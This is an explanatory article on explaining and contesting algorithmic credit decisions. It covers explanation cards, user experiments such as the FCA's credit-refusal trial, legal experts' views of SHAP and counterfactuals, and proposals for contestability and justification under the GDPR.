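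The results apply to tabular data, exactly computed explanations and populations with no gaps in the range of possible cases. They also use a strict standard of proof, under which a recipient may rule out a model only if it is inconsistent with the explanation, however far-fetched the model is. In practice, an applicant can reasonably assume that a bank didn't reverse its formula between 44% and 46%. Günther and colleagues leave such arguments from probability to future research, and they accept that explanations can still help find bugs.

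The positive results are weak because an explanation counts as informative even if it rules out behaviour in only a tiny region. An explanation can therefore be informative without being useful.

The limits of post-hoc explanations matter little for small trees. A tree that is at most three yes-or-no questions deep has no more than eight possible outputs, so the lender can print the whole tree. An explanation is most useful when a tree is too large to read but the lender can still state its maximum depth. Boosted models need care because the sum of hundreds of small trees can be a very complicated function.

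For smooth models, a slope is useful if the lender also states how fast it can change. Suppose that, at the applicant's current income, the score rises at a rate of 4 points per €1,000, and that this rate can change by at most 0.1 points for each extra €1,000. An extra €5,000 must then add between 18.75 and 21.25 points. Without the limit on the rate of change, the slope isn't enough to bound the effect of any particular pay rise.

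The result for GAMs also affects interpretable models. Even if a letter gives exactly the points the model used, the lender also has to publish the curves.

A lender can't rely on good faith alone to close these gaps, because developers can build models whose explanations hide an input the models use.

### What to publish beside an explanation

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose adding the missing information to each explanation. An explanation card tells the recipient which conclusions are safe. For a counterfactual, the provider checks three things that an applicant is likely to assume:

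- Going beyond the suggested change still leads to approval.
- The advice still works if other inputs change a little in the meantime.
- The same change would help similar applicants.

Their example comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card's advice to a refused applicant is to open a savings account and save 100 marks. The card also includes three further points: (1) this works only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, (2) housing makes no difference, and (3) a new job could change the result. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative if the card gives a region for the second or third point, but the first point alone isn't enough.

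A card for our applicant could look like this:

> We refused your application because you scored 465 and needed 600. With an income of €45,000 and your current debt payments of €13,500 a year, you would have scored 610. You would also have passed with a higher income, up to €70,000, or a longer credit history. Your debt payments could rise to €15,000 a year without changing the result. Above that, you would need to earn more, such as about €46,600 with payments of €16,500. We would also refuse other applicants with two years of credit history, incomes between €30,000 and €40,000, and debt payments between €13,500 and €15,000. An extra €15,000 of income would get them approved too. These figures apply only to the scoring formula we used for this decision.

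An income of about €43,400 would have been enough, but the applicant would then have been refused again if debt payments rose by more than about €40 a year. The card uses €45,000 to leave room for ordinary changes.

Cards for SHAP values are more technical. The example card is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. It plots the SHAP values for age among the 50 patients most similar to the patient being assessed, and adds lines showing how much the prediction changes when only age changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't read the plot as the effect of age. In one case, the SHAP values rose with age while the model's prediction for the patient fell.

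Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help providers and deployers meet Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act. They haven't yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings.

A validator or auditor needs other details, which are covered by the ten items in Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 checklist. The table shows the checklist completed for the applicant's Shapley values.

| Item | Entry for the loan refusal |
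|---|---|
| Model and output | The loan formula; one applicant's score of 465 |
| Inputs and display | Income, debt share and history, ungrouped; signed points |
| Baseline | Income 45, debt share 30, history 5; score 640 |
| Treatment of missing inputs | They take the baseline values |
| Calculation | Average over all six orders |
| Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity all hold |
| Approximation error | None; the calculation uses no random draws |
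| Randomisation test | Passed: −60, −65 and −50 became +30, +75 and −3 |
| Faithfulness and stability | Typical error of 15 points over the seven combinations of replaced inputs; one more year of history changes its own value by 30 points and that of debt share by 20 |
| Known weaknesses | Debt share depends on income; the even split of the joint deduction hides that replacing history alone would add 70 points |

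## Testing whether people can use the explanation

The explanation card for our applicant describes the loan formula accurately, but applicants may not understand it. To find out, a lender has to give people the card, set them a task, and compare their results with those of people who did the same task without the card.

### Setting up the test

The right task depends on what the explanation is for.

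| Task | Loan example | Who needs to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model | What would our applicant score with three years of history? | Validators, and applicants planning ahead |
| Catch its errors | Which of these ten refusals rest on wrong data? | Loan officers and validators |
| Decide better | Which of these 20 applicants will repay? | Loan officers |
| Contest | Would you challenge this refusal, and on what ground? | Applicants |

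An explanation can help readers with one task but not another. The answer to the first question is 515, because a third year adds 10 points and removes the joint deduction. Readers who know only the Shapley value for history, −50 for being three years short of the middle person, might assume that each year adds about 17 points and answer 482. They could still use the same letter to notice that the lender has recorded the wrong number of years.

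To isolate the effect of the explanation, the tester needs a control group that sees the model's output without the explanation. A group that works without the model shows whether the output helps at all. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment that makes both comparisons. Intensive-care doctors chose drug and fluid doses for some patients from the medical data alone. For others, they also saw information from human peers, an AI recommendation, or the recommendation with the importance of each input.

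Some experiments compare AI advice only with no AI, which measures the combined effect of the advice and its format. Showing what a particular kind of explanation adds requires comparing different formats. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* allows both comparisons, because 24 physicians worked unaided and 77 received a language model's advice in one of three formats.

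The test must include cases where the model is wrong. If every output is correct, any explanation that makes people trust the model will look helpful. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a pilot study, used only correct advice and lists this as a limitation.

Testers can also make the explanation itself wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the contributions among the inputs in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If people do as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

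A test needs large groups to detect small differences. Suppose half of applicants spot an error with one letter and 40% with another. A lender needs about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Clear models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on whether people work better with a model whose workings they can see. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear regression that used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw a black box. For ordinary apartments, all versions gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed.

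The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve more, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two were a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and an invented one-bedroom with three. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced both far too high.

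People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. They followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-input black box, although copying the model would have made participants more accurate on average. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The results for the two-bathroom apartment were mixed, but people with no model priced it more accurately than people who had one.

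A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same results. In the third, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those with a clear model corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also read a note saying that certain apartments were unusual, and the clear model's disadvantage essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

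Our lender's specification requires a warning when an input is outside the range of past cases. Such a warning could miss the apartment, because neither one bedroom nor three bathrooms is unusual on its own. The lender should flag unusual combinations too. However, the participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and loan officers who see hundreds of files may notice more.

### Judging credit refusals

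A larger experiment from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, came closer to what a refused applicant has to do. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to accept or challenge five fictional credit decisions, and paid them for correct answers. Two decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals:

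- **Wrong data:** the algorithm used a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- **One input:** the algorithm looked only at debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000.
- **Missing input:** the algorithm did not consider an income of £280,000.

Each participant got one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and averages for past applicants, but did not show how the algorithm used them. The second gave only the inputs the algorithm used, their importance and the direction of their effect. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the approximate percentage of participants who judged correctly and the approximate percentage who considered the information sufficient.

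| Explanation | All five decisions | Wrong data | One input | Missing input | Considered it sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available data | 82 | 92 | 77 | 51 | 62 |
| Inputs used | 79 | 94 | 71 | 40 | 74 |
| Combination | 78 | 94 | 71 | 36 | 75 |
| Combination and rule | 75 | 92 | 59 | 31 | 78 |

People who learned more about the algorithm were worse at noticing flaws in its logic. More than 90% of every group accepted the correct decisions, so the first group wasn't simply more suspicious. Belton and colleagues suggest that more information may make an error harder to find, and that a stated rule may lead people to check whether the lender followed it instead of whether it makes sense. The second explanation fits the finding that adding the rule lowered success on the one-input error by about 12 percentage points.

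The last column shows why asking people whether they are satisfied can mislead. A lender that chose its letter by satisfaction would have picked the one with the worst results. People who got the list of available data were also the least confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, at 72% compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups. Similarly, in the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people reported more confidence in the clear two-input model than in the eight-input black box but did not rely on it more.

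The trial can't show whether any of these explanations is better than a bare refusal, because every group got an explanation. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) explains how the researchers calculated the sample size, using a pre-test and a stricter significance level to allow for three comparisons. Another limitation, which a large sample doesn't remove, is that participants had the applicant's true details in front of them. Real applicants may have to find old bank statements before they can tell that a record is wrong.

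### Experts who trust the charts too much

Training in machine learning doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance on explanations. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists read SHAP charts and the curves of additive models. According to the summary in *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023), a large proportion trusted the explanations too much, especially those from widely used tools. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) also reports that data scientists tend to misuse SHAP. People who have spent months building a model may also accept a chart because it confirms what they already believed.

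This is a reason to plant errors when testing validators. A lender could train a model on data with two columns swapped, so that the SHAP chart shows odd contributions, and then check whether the validator investigates them or invents a plausible story for them.

Heat maps seem to add little to clinicians' accuracy. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave heat maps high ratings for trust and understandability, but those ratings don't show whether the maps improved any diagnosis.

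It is more important to test whether heat maps protect clinicians from a bad model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately biased models, with and without heat maps. The biased models made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and the heat maps did not reliably restore that accuracy. A heat map can show that a model is relying on the wrong part of an image, but the clinician has to notice this and reject the prediction.

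### What legal experts made of four explanations

Lawyers who advise banks or refused customers have to judge whether an explanation meets the GDPR's requirements. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted roughly thirty legal experts on automated decisions, received nine valid responses to a questionnaire, and held six interviews. The experts answered the questionnaire as if they were a bank's in-house legal adviser.

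In the scenario, a bank used a random forest trained on German credit data to refuse two customers, one correctly rated high-risk and the other wrongly. Each expert judged a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations. DiCE produces several different counterfactuals, while LORE gives one rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

| Explanation | Experts | Where they found it wanting |
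|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP chart | 9 | Contained nothing about the customer, and gave no basis for arguing that the customer was creditworthy |
| Local SHAP charts | 8 | Hard to read, with too little about each input; opinions were split on whether they would help someone contest the refusal |
| DiCE | 6 | Did not explain how the bank had chosen the counterfactuals; a small majority thought it suitable for contesting, but not for checking lawfulness |
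| LORE | 4 | Gave too little on the reasons, and did not show how other changes in the customer's situation would move the threshold |

State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts, including one who had "read a paper or two", had trouble understanding the explanations. They tended to prefer local explanations to the global chart, and in the interviews they favoured plain text alongside charts. Two interviewees argued strongly that customers also need a justification, the grounds that make the decision lawful.

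The experts' answers hardly differed between the customer who was a high risk and the one who wasn't. Apparently, an explanation can seem equally adequate or inadequate whether or not the refusal is a mistake. Nine experts are too few to represent the profession, and their views on what an average consumer would understand were guesses. But they pointed out that people can understand an explanation perfectly and still have no legal argument, a problem that a test with consumers might miss.

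### Whether an explanation can overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, published in May, argue that common explanations can't give people sufficient grounds to have a decision reversed. They start from the lender's own standards. A lender wants to approve people who will repay, but can't know this in advance, so it accepts some risk and sets a threshold τ:

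- Correct decision on the available inputs: approve if P(repays | true inputs) > τ
- Actual decision: approve if the model's estimate of P, given the recorded inputs, is above τ

The two can differ because the model's estimate or the recorded inputs are wrong. If the applicant can prove that the two lead to different decisions, then by its own principles the lender should reverse the refusal.

A counterfactual doesn't prove that a decision was wrong. Suppose an applicant to our lender has an income of 52, a debt share of 41 and a history of 2 years. The lender refuses the application because the score is 565. With a debt share of 40, the score would have been 608 and the lender would have approved it. The applicant might reasonably object that people this similar should get the same decision. If so, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval, in which case the refusal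 is correct.

The same problem affects other methods. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, the model's probabilities are probably wrong for this applicant or similar ones, but correcting them might not change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove such results even assuming that the applicant's intuition is right, which it often isn't. For example, a lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

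One reply is that this sets the standard too high. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) separate the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and require only the first, a serious possibility of error. The 43-point drop at a debt share of 41 might well be enough to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that nearby errors can be a starting point, but note that most models make errors somewhere. If every nearby error triggered a review, almost any refused applicant could demand one.

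A stronger reply concerns discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is about the applicant's own case, so it doesn't depend on guessing which of two neighbours the model got wrong. Huang and Grote argue that such a statement can justify a demand to revoke the decision, even if a smaller change would also have led to an interview.

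An applicant can use a counterfactual to show discrimination only if they receive one that reveals it, and the lender or employer usually chooses which one to send. Changing race or gender alone might not alter the decision, even if changing both would. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check. Some cases also require information that a counterfactual doesn't provide. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was rejected after taking personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have led to an interview, but he would also have to show that his illness caused the result and didn't affect his work.

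Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is a compromise, because more answers make it easier to copy the model or infer private data. They acknowledge that the proposal removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals, which were cheap and required no expertise.

### Evidence about the decision itself

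Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is evidence that an input is wrong. Suppose our applicant's record shows debt payments of €13,500 a year, but €4,500 of that belongs to somebody else. Correcting the error lowers the debt share to 30% and raises the score to 550, which is still too low for approval. If €10,000 belongs to somebody else, the score rises to 605 and the lender should approve, because it could hardly object without questioning its own model.

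Counterfactuals are an unreliable way to find errors in the recorded data, so Huang and Grote consider it easier and safer to show people the data and ask them to confirm it.

The second kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender trains ten such models, of which seven refuse the applicant and three approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least three of the ten models are wrong about this person. This is a good reason to doubt an automatic refusal, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, since the seven models that refused may be right. Disagreement seems better suited to triggering a review than to deciding its outcome.

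The third is evidence the model never considered. A student flagged for cheating by detection software could produce dated drafts, and a loan applicant could produce a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that adding information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it optimally. In practice, a lender has no formula for weighing a job contract, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

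They argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all three, through the rights to contest a decision and express a view, and the duty to correct inaccuracies. That reading goes further than the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which did not require a lender to disclose how other models would have decided.

### Justification instead of explanation

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) calls technical explanations of credit decisions a "regulatory fiction", because a lender can comply with the law on paper while the consumer learns nothing useful. Lawyers in earlier studies, who were used to working with facts, evidence and arguments, didn't know how to interpret text in which software had highlighted the most influential passages.

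Górski separates how someone reached a conclusion from the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but isn't expected to disclose the mental process behind the decision. Nor can a judge justify a judgment merely by reporting that an expert witness had decided the matter. Górski wants a bank that relies on a credit score to meet the same standard by giving the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and a chain of reasoning that the consumer can respond to.

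The loan formula subtracts 40 points when an applicant has both a high debt share and a short history, but it doesn't show why. If the lender had to justify the deduction, the applicant could ask for evidence that such borrowers default more often.

A lender could write a convincing justification without looking at the model. If the model had refused our applicant because of a postcode, a letter about debts and credit history would still sound sensible, but it would not meet the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure actually applied. Górski suggests that language models, supported by logical rules, could help to write justifications, although he acknowledges that their output can be false. Using them could make the problem worse, because language models' explanations of their own output often omit what influenced it.

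Górski doesn't reject technical methods altogether, since a person could use their results to write the justification. The best version of his proposal would therefore keep the explanation and add a justification to it. The lender would state which inputs the model used and how, then defend using them that way.

### What else a challenger needs

For our refused applicant, a useful file would contain more than attributions or a counterfactual.

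| Information or right | What the applicant could do with it |
|---|---|
| The recorded inputs, the facts behind them and their sources | Show that some of the €13,500 belongs to somebody else |
| The rule and the lender's grounds for it | Question the 40-point deduction |
| Error rates for similar applicants | Argue that the model is unreliable for people with short histories |
| A chance to submit new evidence | Add a job contract or proof of savings |
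| Review by a person who can change the result | Have someone weigh all of this |

Error rates are hard to supply because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. It may have no repayment records for people who scored about 465. It could report results for applicants just above the pass mark, use records from when it lent more freely, or approve a small random sample of people below the mark. Without such data, it can't know how many of its refusals were mistakes.

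In the FCA trial, the people who saw the rule were the worst at noticing what it left out. The lender should therefore show a question with the rule, such as "Is there anything important about your finances that this rule leaves out?" The trial didn't test such a question, so the lender would have to try it on applicants first.

A loan officer who starts with the score of 465 and a neat list of reasons may miss such flaws too, and only confirm that the arithmetic is right. The third apartment experiment suggests having the officer read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the score and its explanation. The lender can test this by adding files with known errors to the review queue and counting how many the officers catch.
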